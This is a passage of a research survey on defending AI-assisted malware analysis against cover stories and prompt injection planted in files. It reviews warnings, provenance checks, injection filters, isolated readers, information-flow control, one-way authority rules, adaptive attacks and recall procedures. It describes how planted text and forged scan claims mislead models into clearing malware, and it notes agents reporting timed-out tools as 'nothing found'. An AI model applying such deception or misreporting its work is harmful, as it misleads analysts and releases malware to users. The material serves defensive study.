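The paired test ran the same 35 malicious Windows files, all carrying the cover story, through the model with and without the warning. Both sets of runs took place at the same time and used the same version of Gemini, so differences in the files or a model update cannot explain the results.

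| Verdict on the attacked file | Usual instructions | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | 15 |
| Unknown or suspicious | 2 | 7 |
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |

Fourteen files were judged benign without the warning but not with it, and no file changed the other way. If the warning had no effect, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and all 14 would go the same way about once in 8,000 tests. If every verdict below malicious counts as a success for the attacker, the warning reduced successes from 31 to 22. Nine files changed in the defender's favour and none in the attacker's. By chance, all nine would go the same way about once in 256 tests.

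The warning clearly helped, but Gemini still cleared 43% of the malware (95% confidence interval roughly 28% to 59%). Choi and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough. A warning alerts the model that the story may be false but gives it no independent way to check. The model can only compare the story with the rest of the file, and the attacker chose a story that fits.

A few extra sentences in a prompt add almost nothing to the running cost. Their effect on false alarms is unknown, because every file in the test was malicious. Even a model that called everything suspicious would have let no file through as benign. A more distrustful model might flag more genuine security products. At the company in the worked example, each percentage point rise in the false alarm rate would add 99 files a day to the review queue.

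The result also comes from one model, run once per file under each set of instructions. The attacker did not revise the cover story to get around the warning, as a real attacker might after reading a few reports.

### Checking the file's claims outside the model

A provenance check uses ordinary software to test a claim about where a file came from. Choi and colleagues propose adding these checks to the evidence builder, which would then mark each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted before it reaches the model.

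For Windows programs, the evidence builder could verify the digital signature itself instead of trusting text that mentions one. It could compare the claimed maker with the owner of the signing certificate, and the file's name, size and version format with records of the maker's real products. For Linux programs, it could check the file's build identifier, the package the file came from and the records of the distribution that supplied it.

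Suppose a malicious program claims to come from a company called Example Security. The company and the results below are invented.

| What the file contains | Check outside the model | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Example Security's name in the metadata | Compare it with the owner of a valid signing certificate | Unverified, because the file has no signature |
| Text saying that Example Security signed the file | Look for a signature in the part of the file reserved for one | Contradicted, because there is none |
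| Version number 8.2 | Compare it with the company's list of releases | Contradicted, because the company never released version 8.2 |
| An explanation that the program captures the screen to investigate attacks | None available | Unverified |
| Imports of screen-capture functions | Read the import table | A fact about the file |

These checks would show the model that the program can capture the screen, that nobody has confirmed the innocent explanation, and that two of the supporting claims are false. Otherwise, the model would receive all five items as evidence from the file and have to determine which ones are reliable.

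The most important claim in a cover story is usually about the program's purpose, and no database can confirm why a program captures the screen. Provenance checks can test only the surrounding claims, such as who signed the file. A real signature from Example Security would make the explanation more believable, but it would prove only that someone with the company's signing key had approved the file. Attackers sometimes steal such keys, and the Hades worm could obtain valid build records for infected packages.

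Legitimate software often fails these checks too. Many small developers don't sign their programs, and a list of known products will always be incomplete. If 30% of the 9,900 clean files in the worked example contained a claim that the checks could not verify, treating every such file as suspicious would send 2,970 files a day to analysts. It would be better to ignore unverified claims and judge those files on the remaining evidence.

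The warning experiment suggests that a model may not be able to ignore a claim once it has read it. The evidence builder could instead withhold unverified explanations, and Choi and colleagues note that leaving out text that justifies the file might change their results. But a program's text may also include useful evidence, such as the address of the attacker's server or a ransom demand, so the software would need a reliable way to decide what to remove. Attackers could also imitate the new labels, much as the Gaslight malware imitated messages from analysis software, unless the evidence builder keeps its own fields separate from the file's text.

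Choi and colleagues did not measure any of this, because their evidence builder does not yet produce verified fields. It is therefore unknown how many of the 15 remaining benign verdicts provenance checks would have prevented, or how many clean files they would have affected.

### Filters for planted instructions

An injection filter searches outside text for instructions aimed at the model, and removes them or raises an alarm. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a filter called CAD and compares it with ten other defences. For each sentence, CAD computes an embedding and measures how much the embedding of the whole text and the user's request changes when that sentence is removed. A small classifier uses both results to decide whether to delete the sentence.

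The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in data that an AI agent reads. The fixed attack used the same template each time, while the adaptive attack repeatedly revised its text after testing it against the defended agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the table shows selected results.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
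|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| Spotlighting | 52.6% | 46.8% | 58.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 62.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 47.4% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

PIGuard appeared as secure as CAD against the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack got past PIGuard more than three times as often. PIGuard also prevented the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. When there was no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed attack, so the higher of the two figures is the safer estimate for each row.

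Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Its result here was weak, but in an earlier study by Hines and colleagues it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and the earlier study's warning that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. The two tests may also have used different attacks, models and versions of the marking.

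The agent ran about as fast with CAD as with no defence, while DataFilter made it two to three times slower. Liu and colleagues also retrained CAD on reworded attacks, which could reduce successful adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero, though the agent completed modestly fewer tasks. On a harder benchmark with longer tasks and no attacks, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with the original CAD and 46.7% with no defence.

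Other filters and specially trained models have done much worse against determined attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Nasr and colleagues defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time and bypassed 12 others about as easily.

None of these tests used malware. A filter in a malware pipeline should also report any planted instruction it deletes, since the instruction is evidence of malice.

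A cover story is harder to filter because it contains no instructions. Breitinger and colleagues explain the problem using DataSentinel, a detector that gives a model a test instruction together with the suspect text. If the model fails to carry out the test instruction, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. A false description of a program doesn't interfere with the test instruction, so DataSentinel raises no alarm even if the model accepts the description as true.

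CAD's use of context might not help either, because a sentence explaining what a program does is relevant when the user asks whether the program is harmful. The sentence may fit in particularly well if the attacker chose a story that matches the program's other features. Even a filter trained on cover stories would need outside evidence to tell a false product description from a true one.

### A reader with no tools

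Designers can also assume that the file will sometimes mislead the model, and limit the consequences. One way is to use an isolated reader, a language model that reads the hostile file but has no tools and can return only fixed fields. A separate component that never sees the file's text then decides what to do with the answers.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases this approach on the general rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger harmful actions. The paper describes six designs that follow the rule and works through ten example applications, but includes no benchmark tests.

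One of the designs, called map-reduce, would suit a service that analyses many files. A separate copy of the model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, and ordinary software combines the answers. A hostile file could then corrupt its own result but not the report on another file.

In the "dual LLM" design, which the paper credits to Simon Willison, a privileged model plans the work and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text. Software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "report 1". The privileged model can direct a tool to save or send report 1, but cannot read it. A malware pipeline could use this design to show an analyst the full report without passing its text to other models.

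Some tasks require the privileged model to know something about the text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow the isolated reader to return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. Their shopping agent never sees a product review. Instead, the reader gives it two numbers for each review, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. They also built agents for scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs, and report that prompt injection never succeeded against any of the three.

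For malware, the fields might be a verdict, a malware type from a fixed list and the address of the most suspicious function. Software can force the model's output to fit this form, so the model has nowhere to write an order to another agent. However, a fixed form has no room for behaviour its designers did not anticipate. For example, Code Insight's mention of a custom overlay in the fake Adobe Lightroom program would not have fitted.

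### Tracking where data came from

An agent that can use tools needs further limits. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, a trusted model writes a short program before any untrusted data arrives. The program specifies which tools to use and when an isolated model should read the data. Hostile text can affect the values that pass through the program, but it can't add a step.

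*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as a layer of rules around an unmodified model. Before each tool call, this layer checks where the data came from and whether the rules permit the call. The paper criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for the programs, because some features of the language make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, is more flexible than CaMeL. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable, and the planning model can ask an isolated model about the contents. The planning model can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, and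 the rules may block it from taking important actions. Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can choose to read it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules off, and never against FIDES with its rules on. Under the same rules, the ordinary agent also blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks in three of the four environments.

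| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These are completion rates without an attack. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, reaching 68% on travel tasks. The drop in completion rate also depends on how much a task relies on untrusted text. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

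The score of zero excludes attacks that altered text without changing the agent's course of action or leaking private data. Costa and colleagues excluded these and other kinds of apparent success after checking AgentDojo's results by hand. That is reasonable for a test of whether an attacker can control an agent, but in malware analysis an altered report is the harm that the defence needs to prevent.

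Kolluri and colleagues later built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives its planning model the rules so the model can avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it needed about half as many human approvals as FIDES (19 against 37 across the benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). With o3-mini, it completed 59% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES. On a separate web-browsing benchmark, it blocked every attack.

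Prudentia can also prompt a person to approve a piece of untrusted text, which it then treats as trusted. This saves time when an email lists ten legitimate tasks, because the person approves one text instead of ten actions. It would be risky in malware analysis, because an analyst who believed a cover story could approve the attacker's text as trusted data.

Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building AI agents. Developers can try this kind of tracking without building it themselves, but they still have to decide which data to trust and which actions need protection.

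### A fixed field can hold the wrong answer

A field that accepts only "benign" or "malicious" can't carry instructions to another model. Costa and colleagues note that a yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit. That may still be all an attacker needs, because a false "benign" is enough to make an approval gate release malware.

The papers on isolation acknowledge this limit. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not address attacks that mislead the model with false information. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a hostile document can still get itself marked as an invoice, and a job applicant's CV can still persuade the isolated model to overstate the applicant's experience. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. A malware pipeline might treat an empty summary as a report with nothing suspicious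 in it, unless it checked for missing reports.

In digital forensics demonstrations by Breitinger and colleagues, text planted on a seized device made an AI system reach a false conclusion, write the attacker's content to the analyst's computer and send network traffic that could alert the suspect. Isolating the model from tools would have prevented the last two, but the model could still have reached the false conclusion.

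The cover-story experiment already used fixed verdicts, and Gemini still cleared most of the malicious Windows files. Removing Gemini's written explanation would have protected other models from that text, but probably would not have changed the verdicts. Splitting the verdict into smaller questions can also fail. In Choi's *MARS* experiments, planted text removed most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's alerts even when the model only listed claims and software scored them.

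Isolation would be more useful combined with provenance checks. The model could give a verdict and list, by number, the claims that support it. If a benign verdict relied on an unverified claim, ordinary software could change the verdict to suspicious. In the invented record, this would stop the model from clearing the program based on the program's own explanation for capturing the screen.

Nobody has published a test of this combination, and it could fail if a model bases a benign verdict on the cover story but lists only verified facts in support, such as a valid signature made with a stolen key. The software would then accept the verdict, because it can check the listed facts but not whether the verdict was based on them.

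## Defences where the report is used: limits on authority, independent checks and recovery

Some false reports will get past every check on the model that writes them. The harm they do depends on which decisions they determine at the approval gate, in the alert queue or in the training set, and on whether anyone can undo those decisions later. Canale has tested limits on a model's authority with simulated alerts, and other researchers have tested second opinions on source code. The advice on missing reports, storage and recall is based on argument and ordinary security practice.

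### Letting a report hold a file but not release it

Under a one-way rule, a report with a malicious or suspicious verdict holds a file until another check is complete. If the verdict is benign, the pipeline releases the file only if another check, such as an antivirus engine or a sandbox, also finds nothing wrong. A successful cover story therefore removes only one of the possible alarms.

The table estimates the burden of each defence for the invented company from the worked example, on a day when all its malicious files carry an attack. For majority voting, we assume the company adds another language model with the same error rates as the first. For the last column, we assume an analyst spends ten minutes on each stopped file.

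| Rule | Malicious files released | Clean files stopped | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone decides | 20 | 99 | 30 |
| One-way rule: the report or the detector can hold a file | 8 | 295 | 65 |
| Majority of three, if the two models err independently | 26 | 8 | 14 |
| Majority of three, if the two models err on the same files | 40 | 198 | 43 |
| A benign report cancels the detector's alarm | 52 | 2 | 8 |

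Majority voting releases more malware than the detector alone, because two misled models can outvote a correct alarm. The one-way rule catches 12 more malicious files than the detector alone but takes 35 more hours of work, about three for each extra file. The company could reduce this work by sending held files to a sandbox first and giving analysts only those that remain unclear.

The number of clean files stopped also depends heavily on the model. In the test by Sava and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 97% of the malware malicious or suspicious, but also two thirds of the clean files. At the invented company, a rule that held every file with either label would stop about 6,600 clean files a day. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it would stop about 620, but the reports would fail to flag 23 of the 100 malicious files instead of three, even without an attack.

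Benign reports also need the tighter limit because later models may not check them. In Liu and Gao's source-code experiments, models checked false assurances less often than false alarms.

The one-way rule works only if the other check could detect the malware. If an antivirus engine finds nothing in a plain-text skill for an AI agent, that is little evidence that the instructions are harmless. A registry that accepts such files needs a reviewer or a second kind of analysis before it can release them.

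### A looser rule, tested on simulated alerts

A strict one-way rule loses most of the time a language model could save, because the model can never dismiss a false alarm. Canale tested a compromise in which ordinary software first gave each security alert a risk score and sent alerts scoring 0.9 or higher to analysts without calling the model. A few rare and severe signals also bypassed the model. The model could close any other alert only if it judged the alert benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

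Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and still passed all 25 attacks to analysts. In three new periods, it failed to pass on four of 23 such attacks.

This is the best available test of limited authority, but the same protection may not work for files. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed parts of real attacks. None of those attacks disappeared from view in the first three periods, because each had raised another alert, often on a connected account or machine. A suspicious file may produce only one report, so one wrong decision could release it.

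The rule also relied on a confidence score that the model itself wrote. A small model that Canale had trained for the task gave a score of 0.9 with every answer, so it always met the confidence requirement. One version lost 15 of the 25 attacks. The limit based on the software's risk score still worked, because the model could not change that score.

Canale also let an attacking model revise its cover stories after seeing each verdict. Within eight attempts, the attacker got Gemini's smaller flash-lite model to close 56% of the targeted cases without the confidence and risk limits, and 30% with them. For Gemini 4, which faced at most four attempts, the limits reduced the share of targeted cases closed from 17% to 8%. In the complete pipeline, the attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks, but that is too few to show that the pipeline rarely fails.

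### A missing report should start another check

ESET recommends that no language model should have sole authority to call code safe, and that missing output should trigger further checks. A pipeline can follow this advice only if it records why the output is missing. Software that acts before a scan result arrives can expose users to unchecked code. ClawHub, for example, at first let users install skills without a clear warning while their scans were still pending.

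| What happened | What the pipeline should record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Refused, with the provider's error | Try another model, then a sandbox |
| The analysis timed out or crashed | Unfinished, with the step that failed | Retry with tighter limits, then use a sandbox |
| The model received only part of the file | Incomplete, with the parts left out | Analyse the missing parts before allowing a benign verdict |
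| The scan is still pending | Pending | Hold the file |
| A tool failed during the analysis | Tool failure, not "nothing found" | Run the tool again or use a different one |

*AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for analysts who direct AI agents, warns that an agent may report that a tool found nothing when the tool actually timed out. It also recommends confirming that the agent covered every assigned item before accepting that it has finished. If the agent refuses a request, the guide suggests retrying, narrowing the request or joining the provider's programme for security researchers.

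Some models become cautious when evidence is missing, but a pipeline shouldn't rely on this. Sava and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the metadata of 200 programs but none of their code. It called one malicious, marked 145 suspicious and cleared 54. All 54 were clean, but almost half of the clean programs would have needed another check. The files contained no cover stories, so the test doesn't show whether the model would stay cautious when given one.

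Holding every failed analysis also creates work for analysts. If 1% of 10,000 daily files produced no usable report and each took ten minutes to review, analysts would spend almost 17 hours a day on them. An attacker could make this worse by submitting thousands of files designed to fail. ESET warns of a related tactic, in which an attacker steers an AI agent towards actions that need human approval and benefits from the delay. Automatic retries, a separate queue and a limit on submissions from each account should reduce the burden, though they can't remove it.

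Before using a model, a company can estimate the ordinary workload by testing models several times on representative cases and recording how often each gives a usable answer, as Talos recommends. A sudden rise in refusals after deployment could then indicate either an attack or a change by the model's provider.

### Why a second model should not see the first verdict

A second analysis is useful only if it can reach a different conclusion. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how an earlier verdict affects models that look for security flaws in source code. Eight models examined 435 flawed C and C++ functions and 435 matching functions without the flaw. Some prompts said that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, and others said it had marked the same code vulnerable.

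Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for the flaws was 28 percentage points higher after the "vulnerable" label than after the "safe" one. The rate was 41 points higher for Llama 3.3 but only four points higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was about nine points lower for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3, so an earlier verdict doesn't always make a model more likely to agree with it.

False alarms rose almost as much as correct detections, by 32 points for Claude. The label made the models more likely to flag code but no better at recognising flaws. Similarly, a second malware model that reads "benign" in the first report may be less likely to raise an alarm, even though the evidence in the file is the same.

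An attacker can exploit this by faking the earlier check. Shahriar and colleagues combined forged author details, a reassuring description and a fake list of passed scans. Such attacks hid up to 97% of the flaws that a model had previously detected, and telling the model to ignore the surrounding text did not solve the problem.

Zeltser advises analysts to hide earlier reports from an AI agent, because it may reuse their conclusions, and to describe the sample in neutral terms. This is professional advice with no experiment behind it, but it agrees with the source-code results. Search tools should also exclude earlier reports, since an agent could otherwise find them in the company's case store. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* uses a suitable starting point for alerts, giving each system one alert and requiring it to search the security records for its own evidence.

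ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark used in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), uses recorded attacks with known answers. A company could test a second reviewer the same way before trusting it.

### Checking claims instead of repeating the verdict

A second model can also check the first report's claims one by one. Liu and Gao used a separate call to compare each claim with the source code, then gave the model making the final verdict a list of the claims that the code contradicted. When the notes contained false assurances, this check raised DeepSeek's detection of real flaws from 54% to 66% on functions not used to develop the method. Alibaba's qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, a difference small enough to be chance.

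Simpler changes to the prompt were less dependable. Presenting the assurances as unverified claims raised DeepSeek's detection from 64% to 82% in the first test. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Removing the contradicted claims helped less than showing that they were false.

For malware, the checking model could receive the file's code and the list of claims, but not the verdict. It could test a claim such as "this function only reads a settings file", but it could not test a cover story about the program's purpose.

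The checking model also needs access to the whole file. In Sava and colleagues' pipeline, software chose the first functions for the model to read, and an agent could then explore others. Across nine set-ups, exploration corrected the verdict on 30 clean files and changed it from right to wrong on 11. For malware, it corrected nine verdicts and made 18 wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. If the first selection contained nothing suspicious, the agent had little to direct it to the malicious code.

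### How many opinions several models provide

Hiding the first report prevents copying, but separate models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

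A task closer to malware analysis gave a similar result. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.5, so three models provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and five as much as 1.67.

Voting may therefore add little to the best single model. In Kohli's main test, nine models together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best one alone was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the group. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

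The overlap in models' errors varies by subject. Chen found mathematics problems that all 67 models got wrong, but among 130 graduate-level science questions given to 52 models, there were none that every model got wrong. A company can't assume a fixed level of independence and needs to measure it on its own files.

Voting among language-model agents has helped in ordinary malware detection. In *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026), a system that compared programs with known examples had an F1 score of 95.8%. One language-model agent raised it by 0.6 percentage points, and five voting agents raised it by 2.6. These gains came without an attacker, and a cover story could mislead all five agents at once, so the result supports using voting to reduce ordinary errors but not to protect against poisoning.

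A sandbox is probably a better independent check than another model that reads the same text, because it records what the program does, although some malware can evade it.

### What to save with each verdict

A company can't withdraw a false report if it doesn't know where the report went. The following records would make that possible:

| Record | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| The file's hash | To find saved verdicts on the same file |
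| The model's version, instructions and settings | To find other reports that may share the fault |
| The evidence sent to the model, including any omissions | To repeat the analysis and see what the model missed |
| The source of the verdict: a model, engine, sandbox or analyst | To keep unconfirmed labels apart from confirmed ones |
| Earlier reports used in the analysis | To trace conclusions that depend on a false claim |
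| An expiry date | To prevent an old verdict from remaining in use indefinitely |

The record of a verdict would need to name the model that produced it, not just "AI". In Sava and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B gave the same verdict on only 48% of the 600 files, even with the same instructions and limits.

Saving the evidence doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Liu and Gao printed the relevant line of source code beside each claim, but this did not reduce the effect of false assurances, even when the line contradicted the claim. The separate checking step was more effective because it required a model to compare each claim with the code.

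Training labels need particular care. *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026) describes a malware classifier trained on labels from several language models. Majority voting gave better labels than individual models on a 200-sample reference set. An early version that chose a broad category and then a narrower one did worse, because mistakes in the first step carried into the second. The researchers could detect this problem because they had a separate reference set. If a company mixed model-written labels into its reference set, the same errors could appear in both the training and test data.

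An expiry date limits how long a false verdict lasts. In the earlier caching example, a false verdict affected about 2,000 lookups. If it expired after five days and the new analysis was correct, the total would fall to about 820. If each new analysis had a 50% chance of repeating the mistake, the total would average about 1,160. Reanalysing a million saved files every five days would require 200,000 analyses a day, so the company might reserve short expiry times for new files and unsigned programs.

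### One recall, from the cache to the training set

Suppose a password stealer with a cover story is reported as benign on day 1. On day 20, an investigator finds it sending passwords to an attacker. The company and numbers are invented, but each step follows from the records above.

1. The investigator withdraws the saved verdict. New lookups return "unknown" and hold the file. The old report stays in the archive so that the team can trace its effects.
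2. The lookup log identifies 140 computers that received the benign verdict. The team checks which ones ran the file, isolates those machines and changes the affected passwords.
3. The case store contains three cases that cite the report. The team reopens one that an analyst closed because of it and removes the false maker's name from another. The third contains a model-written summary that two later reports used, so the team withdraws both and repeats the analyses without it.
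4. The file entered the training set on day 7 with a benign label. The team corrects that label and sets aside 30 other labels that came from the resulting classifier until another source confirms them.
5. The team retrains the classifier and runs it on the 130,000 files that the faulty version had judged since day 7. Analysts examine the 260 files whose verdicts changed.
6. The team searches for similar cover stories in other files that the same model version cleared, then analyses those files again.

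Without a record of sources, the team could correct the original verdict but would probably miss the summary and the 30 derived labels. Even with good records, some of the 260 changes might come from ordinary variation in retraining, and the new classifier could repeat some of the old one's mistakes. The recall also can't recover passwords the attacker has already stolen.

An attacker might also try to get a competitor's clean package withdrawn by complaining that it is malicious. The registry could reduce this risk by requiring evidence from the file before it starts a recall, and by changing the disputed verdict to "unknown" instead of "malicious".

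On a smaller scale, Zeltser similarly advises that when a claim proves wrong, the agent should drop it and recheck every conclusion that relied on it. No one appears to have published a test of a full recall in a malware pipeline. A company could run an exercise with a harmless file and a deliberately false report, then count how many copies and derived records its staff find.

### Whether human reviewers catch false reports

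Companies often rely on a person as the final check, but most studies of analysts measure whether a model helps them work, not whether they notice a false report. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 153 practitioners, then observed 24 novices and 24 experts for more than 109 hours in total as they examined two programs in tasks resembling security competitions.

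Basque and colleagues found that novices using a language model understood software about twice as quickly and reached the level of experts, mainly because the model summarised functions for them. Experts hardly improved. The participants had the programs in front of them, so they could check the model's answers. An analyst who receives only a finished report has less chance to find a mistake.

*Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) compared analyses done with and without a model. In one comparison, the assisted analysis identified two behaviours that the unaided one did not, but missed that a web address contained an encrypted value. The model also invented, exaggerated and omitted details. Incoherent answers usually revealed these errors, but some errors took experience and close attention to notice. Readers could not rely on incoherence to detect a well-written cover story.

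The evidence on speed is more encouraging. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a 2023 Microsoft trial of its own security assistant, in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. The survey also describes a 2025 field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, most often to understand commands (31% of the activity). Neither result shows what share of false malware reports analysts would accept.

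Liu and Gao summarise studies in other fields in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI advice. Explanations helped when people could check the answer more easily than they could solve the task themselves. Asking people to decide before seeing the advice also reduced over-reliance. A malware reviewer could therefore examine the file's evidence and record a provisional verdict before opening the report. This would take longer, so a company might require it only before releasing a high-risk file based on a benign verdict in the report.

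In Canale's simulation, automatic action contained 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and six human reviews a day. Sending every alert to a person contained 32, but raised the median delay to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews to 76 a day. Because Canale simulated the work queue, these figures don't measure how often real analysts would believe a cover story.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how confidence displays and similar signals affect analysts, especially when one kind of error is more serious than another. A useful experiment could draw on two existing designs. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had 24 participants judge alerts with four styles of explanation, after two senior analysts validated the correct answers. *REx86* (2025) used specially written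 malware in a study of students, so the researchers knew in detail what the program did.

Researchers could give analysts such programs with true reports, reports that falsely call them benign, or no report, and record their verdicts and the time they took. They would need enough false reports to estimate precisely how often analysts catch them. If analysts caught 40 out of 50, the observed rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 89%.
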